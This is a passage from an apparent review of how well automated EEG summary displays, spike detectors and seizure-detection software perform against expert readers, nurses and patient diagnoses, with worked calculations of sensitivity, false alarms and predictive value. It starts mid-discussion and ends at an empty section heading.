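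The four single seizures also account for about five-sixths of the fall in sensitivity for the summaries alone, from 67% under the 2.5-minute tolerance to 51% under the one-minute tolerance. Three readers looked for each of these seizures, and of the twelve possible detections they made eight under the looser tolerance but only three under the stricter one. The pooled sensitivity falls only from 82% to 78%, because these four are a small share of the 126 seizures.

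A mark two minutes from the start of a seizure may be good enough for triage, since the reader will open the raw EEG around it anyway, but it is a failure if the reader has to time the seizure exactly. The researchers allowed the wider tolerance because ten seconds of EEG took up only 4.4 pixels on the readers' screens.

Haider's team tested an old version of the software on recordings from 2008 to 2010, and detectors have changed since then. For the more recent competition, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran 28 algorithms, submitted by February 2025, on 4,360 hours of EEG that their developers had never seen. The recordings came from 65 patients on an epilepsy ward, and three experts had marked 398 seizures in them. The winning algorithm had a sensitivity of 37% and a positive predictive value of 29%. It made 1.34 false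 detections a day, compared with about 1.7 for Haider's detector. The patients and scoring rules differ too much for a close comparison, but a sensitivity of 37% is far too low for a program that replaces the reader.

Results in the competition also varied considerably between patients. One algorithm had the best average score, but another ranked best most consistently. Developers' own estimates of their algorithms' performance were noticeably higher than the results on the unseen recordings.

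### How averaging hides a seizure

Averaging over channels weakens a local seizure and averaging over time weakens a short one, so a seizure that is both short and local can almost disappear. As an illustration, suppose that a display averages power over 60 seconds and eight channels. Each point then covers 480 channel-seconds. A seizure lasts ten seconds, affects one channel and raises the power there tenfold. If the background power is 1, the average becomes

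(470 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 480 = 1.19.

The display shows a rise of 19%, although the power on the affected channel rose by 900%. More generally, if a seizure multiplies power by *r*, lasts *d* seconds out of *T* and affects *k* channels out of *n*, the average rises by

(*r* − 1) × (*d*/*T*) × (*k*/*n*).

| Increase in power | Duration | Channels affected | Rise in the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tenfold | 10 seconds | 1 of 8 | 19% |
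| Twofold | 10 seconds | 1 of 8 | 2% |
| Tenfold | 60 seconds | 1 of 8 | 113% |
| Tenfold | 10 seconds | 8 of 8 | 150% |
| Tenfold | 60 seconds | 8 of 8 | 900% |

Spectrograms usually colour power on a decibel scale, where a tenfold rise is 10 decibels and a 19% rise is only about 0.8 decibels. Whether a reader would notice such a small change depends on how much the background fluctuates from minute to minute.

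Abundant discharges between seizures make the seizures even easier to miss, because they raise the background power. If they have raised the power on the affected channel from 1 to 5, a seizure that takes it to 10 only doubles it.

Averaging eight channels is realistic, since Haider's displays showed one average for each side of the head, from recordings with 16 channels. Averaging over a full minute loses more detail than averaging over the few seconds in a spectrogram column, though fitting a long recording onto one screen loses detail too. A reader can recover the detail lost in fitting the screen by enlarging the time scale, and Bitar and colleagues note that brief events may require this.

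The results by epoch fit the calculation fairly well, at least for amplitude. Readers who saw only the summaries found an average of 85% of the seizures in the seven high-amplitude epochs and 42% in the other five. Duration seems to have mattered less. These readers found 97% of the brief but strong seizures in epochs 1 and 5, but no more than 42% of the prolonged, weak ones in epochs 3 and 4. There were too few patients to separate the causes cleanly, and two of the low-amplitude epochs, 4 and 10, also had unusually slow seizures, at about one wave per second or less.

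Amplitude-integrated EEG (aEEG), a summary that doctors use widely for newborns, can miss slow seizures because its filter removes slow waves. *Non-invasive technology for brain monitoring* describes how software filters the EEG, finds the highest and lowest amplitude in each second or two, and joins them with a vertical line. According to *Current and Future Uses of Continuous EEG in the NICU*, a review of monitoring in newborn intensive care, aEEG does not detect seizures with fewer than two discharges a second or seizures shorter than 30 seconds. A 90-second seizure is 1.4 millimetres wide on the display, so a ten-second seizure would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. aEEG may also miss a seizure at the front or back of the head, because newborns usually have only two to four electrodes.

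The envelope trend, another summary in Haider's panel, plots the median wave amplitude in each window of 10 to 20 seconds. Brief events affect a median even less than they affect a mean. If a seizure fills less than half the window, more than half the waves are still background, so the median stays within the background's range no matter how tall the seizure waves are.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Electrographic Seizure Detection by Neurophysiologists and Non-Neurophysiologists* (Swisher, White and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier study of newborns in which readers of the envelope trend found 88% of seizures that lasted about a minute or more, 40% of brief ones and 20% of those that evolved slowly. The paper's own study, of adults, found a smaller gap between long and short seizures when neurophysiologists read four kinds of summary together. They correctly judged 87% of the hour-long panels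 with long seizures and 77% of those with short ones. They also correctly judged 94% of panels with generalized seizures, which involve both sides of the head, and 82% of those with focal seizures, which involve only a few electrodes.

### Which patients the studies included

In *Seizure identification in the ICU using quantitative EEG displays* (2010), Stewart, Otsubo and colleagues had already found the same weak points in children. After two hours of training, three neurophysiologists looked for seizures on spectrograms and aEEG without seeing the raw EEG. The 27 recordings contained 553 seizures in 487 hours. Median sensitivity was 83.3% with the spectrogram and 81.5% with aEEG, with only one false detection every 17 to 20 hours. The missed seizures tended to be low in voltage, shorter than a minute, focal, or surrounded by abundant discharges.

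Sensitivity in individual recordings ranged from 0% to 100%. The medians don't show how badly the displays could fail, because a median doesn't depend on how low the lowest values are.

*Detection of seizure patterns with multichannel amplitude-integrated EEG* (Sun, Ma and Lv, 2018), a later study of adults, appears more reassuring. It tested three neurophysiologists who were new to the displays and received four hours of training. They read thirty 24-hour recordings, 20 of which contained a total of 435 seizures. Median sensitivity was 80% with the spectrogram and 81.3% with aEEG, nearly the same as in Stewart's study. But it was at least 70% in every recording, and no reader missed all the seizures in any of them.

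The choice of recordings could explain much of this consistency. Sun and colleagues excluded recordings in which the seizure waves stayed below 20 microvolts, because the displays would not show them properly. They also excluded recordings with more than 20 seizures an hour, which readers could confuse with artifact, and recordings with fewer than five seizures in 24 hours, because so few events would make error rates unreliable. The last reason is statistically sound, but it means the study did not measure how often readers would miss a patient with one to four seizures a day. The voltage limit also removed some of the hardest seizures to see.

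Even with these exclusions, the readers missed about 19% of the seizures on either display, for familiar reasons. One difficult recording had seizures below 35 microvolts, and another had seizures shorter than 20 seconds.

### Why several displays find more than one

Each summary loses different information, so a seizure that is faint on one may be obvious on another. The asymmetry spectrogram, for instance, plots the difference in power between matching electrodes on the two sides of the head. If each side has a background power of 100 and a focal seizure adds 20 on the left, the average for the whole head rises by just 10%, but the difference between the sides goes from 0 to 20. The asymmetry spectrogram does not show a seizure that raises power equally on both sides, but an ordinary spectrogram would show it well.

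*Quantitative EEG*, a conference abstract by Goenka, Boro and Yozawitz (2017), compared several displays on 562 seizures from 58 patients. The full paper, *Comparative sensitivity of quantitative EEG (QEEG) spectrograms for detecting seizure subtypes* (2018), reports the same results. Two epilepsy specialists first identified the seizures on the raw EEG. The researchers then checked whether each display changed visibly from its baseline at the time of each seizure. A different display did best for each type of seizure.

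| Type of seizure | Patients | Seizures | Best display | Seizures visible on it |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Focal | 20 | 125 | Asymmetry spectrogram | 94% |
| Focal, then spreading to both sides | 20 | 187 | Ordinary spectrogram | 84% |
| Generalized from the start | 18 | 250 | Seizure-detector trend | 79% |

The best single display overall was the seizure-detector trend, a graph of the software's estimate that a seizure is under way. It showed 402 of the 562 seizures, or 72%. Adding up the best results in the table gives 472 seizures, so a reader who had all three displays could have seen at least 84%. (This is a calculation from the published counts. The true figure for the three together may be higher, because a display can also show seizures that the best one for that type misses.)

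These percentages measure whether a seizure is visible to someone who already knows when it happened. Finding it in hours of recording is harder. The researchers did not search the rest of the recordings, so they could not count false detections. Goenka and colleagues also included only recordings with at least two seizures, so their results provide no evidence about patients with only one.

The seizure-detector trend did much better here than the detector in Haider's study, although both came from the same manufacturer. One likely reason is that Haider's team counted a detection only when the software's estimate reached its maximum of 1.0, while Goenka's team accepted any clear departure from the baseline. A lower threshold finds more seizures but usually produces more false alarms.

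How much a second display helps depends on how many of the same seizures both displays miss. If two displays each miss 20% of seizures independently, a reader who uses both will miss 4%, but if both miss the same seizures, the second display adds nothing. Real displays fall between these two cases. Swisher and colleagues cite a small study of children in which experienced readers found 50% of seizures with the envelope trend alone and 66% when they also had a spectrogram. Inexperienced readers did not benefit from the second display.

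The experts in Haider's study had five displays but found no larger a share of seizures than readers in earlier studies who had one or two. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the variety of seizures in their sample. Their readers were also told to mark only probable seizures, a stricter instruction than in the study of 113 recordings, where readers marked every uniform stretch of the spectrogram. Extra displays could not have helped much with some of these epochs anyway. Each display is calculated in some way from the size of the waves, so a low-voltage seizure is likely to be faint on all five.

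## Spike detectors and the experts who check them

Spikes are too brief to show up well on most summary displays, so software called a spike detector examines the waves themselves and lists the times of suspected spikes. An expert can check the list, or the hospital can accept it unchecked. Researchers have tried both on the same patients and got very different results.

### From written rules to trained networks

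The earliest detectors used templates, thresholds and hand-written rules to imitate how experts identify spikes by eye, according to *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For example, a program could accept any wave that climbs faster than 3 microvolts per millisecond, lasts between 20 and 200 milliseconds and stands well above the background just before it. A background rhythm of ten waves a second, measuring 50 microvolts from trough to peak, takes 50 milliseconds to rise, so it climbs at only 1 microvolt per millisecond. A spike that rises 100 microvolts in 20 milliseconds climbs five times as fast. Muscle twitches, eye movements and some normal sleep waves can also pass this test, and a low or blunted spike fails it.

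The rules can also be weighted. *A quantitative approach to evaluating interictal epileptiform discharges* turned the six criteria of the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology into measurements and combined them in a single score. Asymmetry between the rise and the fall had the most weight and duration the least. The model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, and a neural network called SpikeNet reached 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen spike higher than a randomly chosen harmless wave, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guesswork.

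A neural network like SpikeNet slides small patterns of numbers, called filters, along the EEG channels and responds strongly where the trace matches a filter. Further layers combine these responses into one score between 0 and 1. During training, software adjusts the filters until the scores come close to experts' labels, so nobody writes the detection rules by hand.

Jing, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Expert-Level Automated Detection of Epileptiform Discharges During Electroencephalogram Interpretation*, trained SpikeNet on 13,262 candidate waves from 1,051 recordings. Eight experts had voted on whether each wave was a spike, and the label was the share who said yes, so five votes gave a label of 0.625. The team then ran a first version of the network on 8,520 recordings whose clinical reports mentioned no spikes. They retrained it on about 6.3 million segments that it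 had scored above 0.43 and 13.2 million lower-scoring ones, all labelled as harmless activity. This taught the network to ignore look-alikes, but because the labels relied on the original reports, it also learned to ignore spikes that clinicians had missed.

### Thresholds and false detections

A detector reports a spike when its score reaches a threshold. In *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, for example, SpikeNet scores a one-second stretch of EEG, moves forward one sample and scores again. The software averages the scores and reports a spike if the average reaches 0.5. Lowering the threshold finds more spikes but also produces more false detections.

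The AUC covers all possible thresholds, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many false detections to expect. It also depends on the examples in the test. SpikeNet's AUC was 0.980, against 0.882 for the commercial detector Persyst 13, but the test left out waves with two to six votes out of eight, the ones experts find hard. SpikeNet's AUC was 0.847 for judging whether a whole recording contained spikes.

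A successor, SpikeNet2, used labels from 24 experts at 18 institutions. In *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, Li, Goldenholz and colleagues (2025) searched spike-free recordings for false detections, added them to the training data and retrained the network. They did this eleven times, lowering the detection threshold as they went, and gathered 52,836 harmless examples that were difficult to classify.

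| Test | SpikeNet | SpikeNet2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC for single waves, Boston hospitals | 0.760 | 0.973 |
| AUC for single waves, Human Epilepsy Project | 0.979 | 0.942 |
| False detections per hour at 90% sensitivity | 52 | 9 |

The ranking of the two networks reverses between the first row and the second, possibly because the harmless examples were chosen differently. In the Boston test, they came from events that researchers had picked out for experts to judge. In the Human Epilepsy Project, they were random stretches that no expert had marked, and few random stretches look like spikes.

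The bottom row matters most to someone who has to check the detections. An hour contains 3,600 seconds, so SpikeNet's 52 false detections an hour correspond to a specificity of about 98.6% per second, and SpikeNet2's nine to 99.75%. These percentages are close, but if a patient has ten real spikes an hour and each network finds nine of them, only 15% of SpikeNet's detections would be real, compared with half of SpikeNet2's. Li and colleagues also calculated the area under a curve of sensitivity against false detections per hour, which was similar for the two networks, at 0.990 and 0.997.

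Other recent detectors perform at roughly the same level, though on different recordings. *A Two-Stage Automatic System for Detection of Interictal Epileptiform Discharges* describes one with 11.6 false detections an hour at 80% sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* reviews a network that had 82.5% sensitivity with fewer than 12 false detections an hour.

### One false spike is enough

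Nine false detections an hour would be a light burden for an expert who checks them, but far too many for a program that diagnoses on its own. A routine EEG lasts about 20 minutes, so it would contain three on average. If they fell at random, only 5% of spike-free recordings would have none. To leave 90% of these recordings clean, the detector could make no more than one false detection every three hours. (Real false detections tend to cluster in recordings with a lot of artifact, which leaves more of the others clean.)

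Finding every spike and classifying a whole recording are therefore different tasks. As with seizures, a program can miss most of the spikes in a recording and still classify it correctly. But one false detection in a clean recording can change the result from negative to positive, even though it would barely affect a spike count.

Kural, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges*, show how a detector can score well on individual segments and still misclassify the whole recording. A 20-minute recording contains 600 two-second segments. If a detector makes one false detection and gets the other 599 segments right, its specificity is above 99%, but it has still labelled the patient's EEG as epileptiform.

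Over-reading is the most common cause of a mistaken diagnosis of epilepsy, and according to Kural and colleagues, an estimated one third of the patients epilepsy centres see for drug-resistant seizures do not have epilepsy. These patients may take unnecessary medicine, lose the right to drive or give up a career, while the condition they do have goes untreated. A false alarm in guided seizure review takes up a few seconds of the reader's time, but a false spike detection that an expert accepts can do more harm than a missed spike.

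### Sixty patients with a known diagnosis

Most tests of spike detectors use experts' opinions as the reference standard. Kural and colleagues used the patients' diagnoses instead. Long-term video-EEG monitoring had recorded a typical attack in each of their 60 patients, so the researchers knew whether the attacks were epileptic. Thirty patients had epilepsy, and the other thirty had conditions that resemble it, such as psychogenic seizures, sleep disorders and fainting.

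The test recordings were 20 minutes long and contained no seizures. To make the task hard, the researchers chose only recordings with sharp waves, whether epileptic or benign. Three experts, each with more than ten years' experience, first read the recordings in full and marked spikes using their own judgment. Reading sessions were at least two months apart. Three detectors, Encevis, SpikeNet and Persyst, also processed every recording, using thresholds fixed in advance. Finally, the same experts reviewed only the detections, this time applying the six formal criteria. The software had grouped similar waves so that an expert could judge a group at once. A majority vote decided each result.

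The bottom row of the table shows the results for SCORE-AI, a 2023 program that was later run on the same test. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Patients with epilepsy identified, of 30 | Patients without epilepsy wrongly flagged, of 30 | Expert's time per recording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts reading everything | 28 | 8 | 160 seconds |
| Encevis alone | 29 | 25 | none |
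| SpikeNet alone | 20 | 11 | none |
| Persyst alone | 30 | 29 | none |
| Encevis, checked by experts | 28 | 2 | 118 seconds |
| SpikeNet, checked by experts | 17 | 1 | 14 seconds |
| Persyst, checked by experts | 23 | 1 | 59 seconds |
| SCORE-AI alone | 26 | 3 | none |

Persyst alone flagged every patient with epilepsy and all but one of the others, so its result gave almost no information about the diagnosis. Expert review of its detections removed 28 of the 29 false positives, but the experts also rejected the true detections in seven patients with epilepsy. Most of SpikeNet's misses occurred before the expert check. It made no correct detections in ten patients with epilepsy, and the experts could not recover these cases because they never saw the rest of the recording. Their check lost three more patients.

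Surprisingly, the same experts also produced fewer false positives when they checked detections than when they read the full recordings. The software may not be the reason, because the experts used the six criteria only when they checked detections, and Kural and colleagues think this probably explains the improvement. To test this directly, the experts would have had to apply the criteria to the full recordings as well.

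The time saved ranged from 26% with Encevis to 91% with SpikeNet, and the most accurate combination saved the least. Experts needed 160 seconds to read 120 ten-second pages, about five times slower than Moura's readers, who were going through day-long recordings. *Moving the field forward* gives a median of 13 minutes for the full clinical assessment and report of a 30-minute EEG. Saving a minute or two of viewing is therefore a modest gain for a routine EEG, though the savings would add up over a days-long recording.

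Sixty patients are too few to rank the better methods. The 95% confidence interval for Encevis with expert review runs from 78% to 99% for both sensitivity and specificity. Developers of Encevis and SpikeNet were among the study's authors. Sensitivity would be lower among ordinary patients, because every patient with epilepsy in the study had spikes in the test recording, while about one in six people with focal epilepsy show none even during long-term monitoring. Specificity might well be higher, because many people without epilepsy have no sharp waves that could be mistaken for spikes.

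### SCORE-AI and the newer validations

SCORE-AI classifies whole recordings rather than marking individual spikes. It labels each EEG as normal or abnormal and sorts the abnormal ones into four categories: focal epileptiform, widespread epileptiform, focal non-epileptiform and widespread non-epileptiform. Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues developed it on 30,493 recordings that 17 experts had labelled (*Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They tested it on 100 recordings from several centres, 9,785 from a single centre and Kural's 60. Its AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the category.

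On Kural's recordings, SCORE-AI was right about 53 of the 60 patients, compared with 50 for the experts who read everything. Meglio (2023), in *AI Model SCORE-AI Shows Clinical Utility in Reading Abnormal EEGs*, reports its specificity as 90%. This result weakens the case that an expert must always check a program's output, since the older detectors had failed on specificity. However, it applies only to routine recordings, because the developers excluded critically ill patients.

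A later study led by Daniel Mansilla of the Montreal Neurological Institute tested SCORE-AI on 104 patients from different regions, recorded on different equipment. According to MDedge's *AI Matches Expert Interpretation of Routine EEGs*, its accuracy was 92%, against 94% for human experts, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it for routine EEGs. Two neurologists commenting on the study had reservations. Wesley Kerr said the researchers had tested the program alone, although in practice it will work alongside a neurologist for a long time. Daniel Friedman said the recordings came from specialist centres with high technical standards, which most of the world's EEGs do not meet.

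SpikeNet2 can also classify whole recordings. Its developers feed the scores from both SpikeNet networks into a simple statistical model, which considers 79 features such as the average score and the number of detections at various thresholds, so a few isolated false detections need not make the result positive. The AUC was 0.958 on recordings from the Boston hospitals and 0.888 on those of the Human Epilepsy Project. It was 0.995 on SCORE-AI's set of 100 recordings, where SCORE-AI itself reached 0.997. But Li and colleagues used only 65 of the 100. They excluded the others as ambiguous because some experts, but fewer than 75%, had seen spikes in them.

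Newer programs are not always better. *Epilepsy-IEDs* (Ao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a program with a sensitivity of 84.6% and an AUC of 0.966, but the AUC fell below 0.9 in epilepsy patients who were not in the training data. In people without epilepsy, the program's specificity was 71.5%.

Combined figures look much better. A 2025 meta-analysis pooled 93 datasets and found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* warns that these figures may be optimistic, partly because data from the same patient may have been used in both training and testing. Ma and colleagues describe an example in which researchers cut 44 hours of EEG from 11 children into overlapping one-second segments and divided the segments at random between training and testing. A network could then be tested on a spike it had been trained on, shifted by a fraction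 of a second.

The best programs are now about as accurate as specialists at deciding whether a good-quality routine EEG is epileptiform. They are less reliable at marking individual spikes, and an expert still needs to check for false detections.

### Eight experts, 13,262 waves

Specialists often disagree about which waves are spikes, so "as accurate as specialists" is a less demanding standard than it sounds. In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, Jing, Herlopian and colleagues (2020) measured how often they disagree, using the same eight experts and 13,262 waves used to train SpikeNet. Nine experts had first gone through 991 recordings with reported spikes and marked every possible spike, 87,636 waves in all. Software sorted these into 12,602 groups of similar shape. The researchers took one wave from each group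 and added 660 random waves from recordings without reported spikes. The eight experts then voted yes or no on whether each wave was a spike, with ten seconds of EEG shown around it.

On average, two experts gave the same answer for 72.4% of the waves. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called kappa corrects for it:

κ = (*P*ₐ − *P*c) / (1 − *P*c).

Here *P*ₐ is the observed agreement and *P*c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.49 for single waves, which implies that the experts would have agreed on about 46% of them by chance. They agreed on whether a whole recording contained any spikes 80.9% of the time, with a higher kappa of 0.69.

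Depending on the pair, two experts gave the same answer for as few as 37.6% of the waves or as many as 86.8%. Yet the experts largely agreed on which recordings had more spikes. They differed mainly in how much evidence they required to call a wave a spike. The researchers built one statistical model that estimated from a wave's shape how likely it was to be a spike, then gave each expert a personal threshold. With these thresholds, the model reproduced between 73% and 88% of each expert's answers. The thresholds ranged from 0.24 to 0.82, so a wave that the model rated at 0.5 would count as a spike for the most lenient expert but not for the strictest.

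Agreement also depends on how many easy cases a study includes. Jing and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which three experts agreed unanimously on 39% of 106 recordings. That study had left out recordings that all three considered free of spikes, and including them raised unanimous agreement to 85%. The 72.4% for single waves comes from a collection of mostly suspicious-looking waves, and the figure for random seconds of EEG would be far higher. But nearly all the experts had trained at the same institution, which may have made them more alike than experts elsewhere.

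### What "expert-level" can mean

If two experts agree on 72% of difficult waves, a detector that agrees with one of them on 72% performs at expert level by that measure. It may still be wrong about many waves, and the test cannot show which. A score much closer to 100% usually means the researchers removed the disputed cases, as in the tests of SpikeNet on clear-cut waves and of SpikeNet2 on 65 recordings.

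The claim that SpikeNet surpassed experts rests on calibration, which compares a reader's answers with the votes of the whole group. For example, a perfectly calibrated reader would mark as spikes 75% of the waves that received six votes out of eight. The average gap between the reader's rate and the group's was 0.183 for the experts and 0.041 for SpikeNet. But the experts had to answer yes or no, while SpikeNet could give a probability. An expert who called a wave a spike exactly when at least five of the eight had voted for it would have an average gap of 0.22, worse than the real experts. The comparison therefore shows that SpikeNet is good at predicting how a panel will split, but not that it makes better decisions about individual waves.

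Li and colleagues compared each expert's sensitivity and false-positive rate with SpikeNet2's curve. On single waves, 44% of the experts did better than the network, with a confidence interval from 25% to 75%. On whole recordings from the SCORE-AI set, 32% did better, with an interval from 0% to 79%. These intervals are too wide to show whether the network outperforms most experts.

In Kural's study, at least two of three experienced readers wrongly found spikes in 8 of 30 people without epilepsy. A program that copied the majority opinion exactly would make the same eight mistakes and still score 100% when measured against it. Using the patient's diagnosis as the reference standard avoids this problem, but a diagnosis can't be used to determine whether a particular wave is a spike, because some people with epilepsy have no spikes and some people who never have seizures do.

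### Four readers with the same seizure software

Experts also disagree about seizures. *Pitfalls in EEG Analysis in Patients With Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus* examined patients with prolonged seizures without convulsions. The readers' kappa was 0.53 when they judged only whether a stretch of EEG contained seizure discharges, and 0.41 when they could also answer "possible". Among patients with only a suspected diagnosis, the readers agreed no more often than they would by chance.

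These differences affect the results of any software whose output experts must interpret. Neurotrend, a program for intensive care, detects rhythmic and periodic patterns and plots them in colour along a timeline, with the raw EEG on a second monitor. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, Koren, Herta and colleagues (2018) gave it to four experienced readers who had not used it before. After two hours of training, they reviewed 76 six-hour recordings from 20 patients. They had five minutes for each recording, which they could extend to seven.

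They took 3.3 minutes on average, or about 13 minutes for a full day. Haider's readers needed a median of 19 minutes for six hours of raw EEG, but Koren's team did not time conventional reading of their own recordings, so the exact time saved is unknown. Mean sensitivity for clear seizure patterns was 86.8%, and mean specificity was 82.2%. Both figures were calculated per recording, not per seizure.

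The published percentages are consistent with 38 recordings with clear seizure patterns and 38 without, which is enough to calculate each reader's errors.

| Reader | Recordings with seizure patterns found, of 38 | Recordings wrongly flagged, of 38 | Mean time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35 | 8 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 26 | 3 | 2.8 minutes |
| 3 | 34 | 4 | 4.0 minutes |
| 4 | 37 | 12 | 3.8 minutes |

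All four readers used the same program on the same recordings. Reader 4 missed one recording with seizure patterns and wrongly flagged twelve, while Reader 2 missed twelve and wrongly flagged three. They seem to have applied different thresholds, much as the experts did with spikes. The mean sensitivity of 86.8% therefore reflects these readers as much as Neurotrend, and a hospital could get a quite different result with different readers.

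Two neurophysiologists set the reference standard by reading all the recordings without a time limit. In about 30% of cases they needed a third reader to settle a disagreement, mostly over how to classify a rhythmic or periodic pattern.

Half the recordings contained seizure patterns, a much larger share than on most wards. At that rate, the average sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of 83%. If only one recording in ten contained seizure patterns, the positive predictive value would fall to 35%, even with an expert making every decision.

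## Summaries and detectors used by bedside staff

Intensive care nurses check patients around the clock, but they are not trained to read raw EEG. The specialists who can read it may not open a recording until hours after a seizure. Researchers have therefore tested whether bedside staff can act on a summary display or an automatic alarm. Relying on these tools comes closer to replacing the expert than spectrogram-guided review does, because a nurse who sees a possible seizure on the display cannot check it against the raw EEG.

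### Nurses and specialists with the same displays

Swisher and colleagues compared how specialists and other staff read 180 one-hour panels from 45 intensive care patients at Duke University. Thirty of the patients had seizures without convulsions. Each panel combined a spectrogram, aEEG, an asymmetry index and a "rhythmicity spectrogram", which highlights the strongest and most regular frequencies. After 15 minutes of training, five neurophysiologists, seven EEG technologists and five nurses judged how many seizures each panel contained, without seeing the raw EEG.

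The nurses recognised 87.1% of the panels with seizures and the neurophysiologists 87.4%, with specificities of 61.6% and 61.1%. The neurophysiologists' years of experience with raw EEG apparently gave them no advantage when they could not look at it. The technologists were more cautious about identifying seizures. They recognised 79.7% of the panels with seizures, but their specificity was higher, at 79.8%.

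All three groups were poor at counting seizures. They picked the right category (none, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 or more than 10) only 51% of the time, so the panels would be a weak basis for measuring seizure burden.

The nurses wrongly flagged 38% of the seizure-free hours, which would mean four or five false alarms in a 12-hour shift for a patient with no seizures. Their positive predictive value was 76%, but only because 58% of the panels contained seizures. It would have been 32% if 17% of the panels had contained them, which is the share of monitored patients at Duke who have seizures, according to Swisher's team. Swisher and colleagues add that seeing so many seizures may have made the readers more willing to report them, in which case sensitivity and specificity would also change on an ordinary ward. They conclude that the displays are not sufficient as the only method of review.

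### A harder set of spectrograms

In *Performance of Spectrogram-Based Seizure Identification of Adult EEGs by Critical Care Nurses*, Amorim, Williamson and colleagues (2017) tested 33 nurses and four neurophysiologists on 40 two-hour spectrograms. The nurses had an hour of training, including ten practice spectrograms, according to Mass General's *Training Critical Care Nurses to Perform Seizure Screening Is Feasible*. The researchers deliberately included many recordings with heavy artifact or borderline patterns, like those a nurse would see in practice.

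The nurses recognised 73.8% of the spectrograms with seizures and made one false alarm every 3.2 hours. The neurophysiologists recognised 66.3% and made one false alarm every 6.4 hours. Overall, the nurses were right 55.7% of the time and the neurophysiologists 67.5%.

These figures are consistent with each other if half of the spectrograms contained seizures. In that case the nurses flagged 73.8% of the spectrograms with seizures and 62.5% of those without, so their flags carried very little information. On a ward where one two-hour stretch in ten contained a seizure, a nurse's flag would raise the probability of a seizure only from 10% to 12%. A neurophysiologist's flag would raise it to 19%, even though the neurophysiologists had lower sensitivity than the nurses.

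### Live reading at the bedside

Both of those tests used stored images. In *Electrographic Seizure Detection by Neuroscience Intensive Care Unit Nurses* (Kaleem, Kang and colleagues, 2021), 65 nurses interpreted a live display of a rhythmicity spectrogram and aEEG every hour while they cared for 109 patients. Two neurophysiologists later read the raw EEG to determine which hours had contained seizures.

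The nurses had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 92%. They detected seizures an average of 132 minutes earlier than standard care did. The table compares these results with the earlier ones. It counts each wrongly flagged stretch as one false alarm. The specificities for Amorim's study and the false-alarm rates for the other two are calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity | One false alarm per |
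|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swisher | Neurophysiologists | 87% | 61% | 2.6 hours |
| Swisher | Technologists | 80% | 80% | 5 hours |
| Swisher | Nurses | 87% | 62% | 2.6 hours |
| Amorim | Neurophysiologists | 66% | 69% | 6.4 hours |
| Amorim | Nurses | 74% | 38% | 3.2 hours |
| Kaleem | Nurses, live | 74% | 92% | 12.5 hours |

One false alarm per shift is far more tolerable than four or five. The improvement is probably due in part to the patients, since Kaleem's team did not fill the study with difficult recordings. A nurse at the bedside can also see when someone is turning the patient or moving the electrodes, which may make artifact easier to recognise. Accuracy fell as the hours of monitoring increased, and brief rhythmic discharges caused mistakes.

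The sensitivity is less certain than the specificity because only eight of the 109 patients had seizures. One patient with many unusual seizures could have changed the sensitivity estimate considerably. The low number also limits the predictive value: if 7% of all hours had contained a seizure, only 41% of the nurses' flags would have been correct. The true share of hours was probably lower, since patients with seizures rarely have them every hour.

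### A seizure detector for newborns

The case for helping bedside staff is especially strong in newborn intensive care, because most seizures there have no outward sign and healthy babies make odd repetitive movements. *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates* (Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which staff relied on what they could see of the baby. They identified only 48 of 526 seizures (9%). Of the 177 events they suspected were seizures, 129 were not.

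Mathieson's team tested a detector later named ANSeR (Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition). The software cuts each channel into overlapping eight-second segments and calculates 55 features of each segment, such as the power in different frequency bands and the number of peaks. A support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes, uses these features to estimate the probability of a seizure. The software combines the channels into a single graph and reports a seizure when the graph crosses a threshold.

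The test used 4,060 hours of unedited recordings from 70 babies, 35 of whom had seizures. The recordings contained 2,061 seizures. The table gives the results at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Seizures detected | False detections per hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 1.20 |

The detector tended to miss seizures that were short, low in amplitude or irregular in rhythm. In one recording it found none of four seizures that lasted about 30 seconds, and in another it found 31 of 55 low-amplitude seizures. Many of the missed seizures still produced a clear peak on the probability graph, but the peak was too low to trigger an alarm. Clinicians could have noticed and investigated these peaks only by looking at the graph.

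False detections often came from breathing and pulse, which can produce a steady rhythm on the EEG. Two babies had particularly high rates of false detection for this reason. Slow waves from sweat and a highly rhythmic pattern during one phase of sleep also caused false detections. Staff can learn to recognise breathing and pulse artifact because the monitor records both signals alongside the EEG, and the artifact's waves coincide with them.

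Like a spike detector, a seizure detector with few false detections per hour can still misclassify many recordings. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reported at least one seizure in 54 of the 70 babies, so it must have flagged at least 19 of the 35 who had none. It classified babies best at a threshold of 0.8, correctly identifying 30 of the 35 with seizures and 31 of the 35 without. The hospital teams had done slightly better, giving antiseizure medicine to 33 of the babies with seizures and not giving it to 30 of those without. The detector therefore had little room to help experienced teams decide which babies had seizures.

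### More seizure hours, but no more babies

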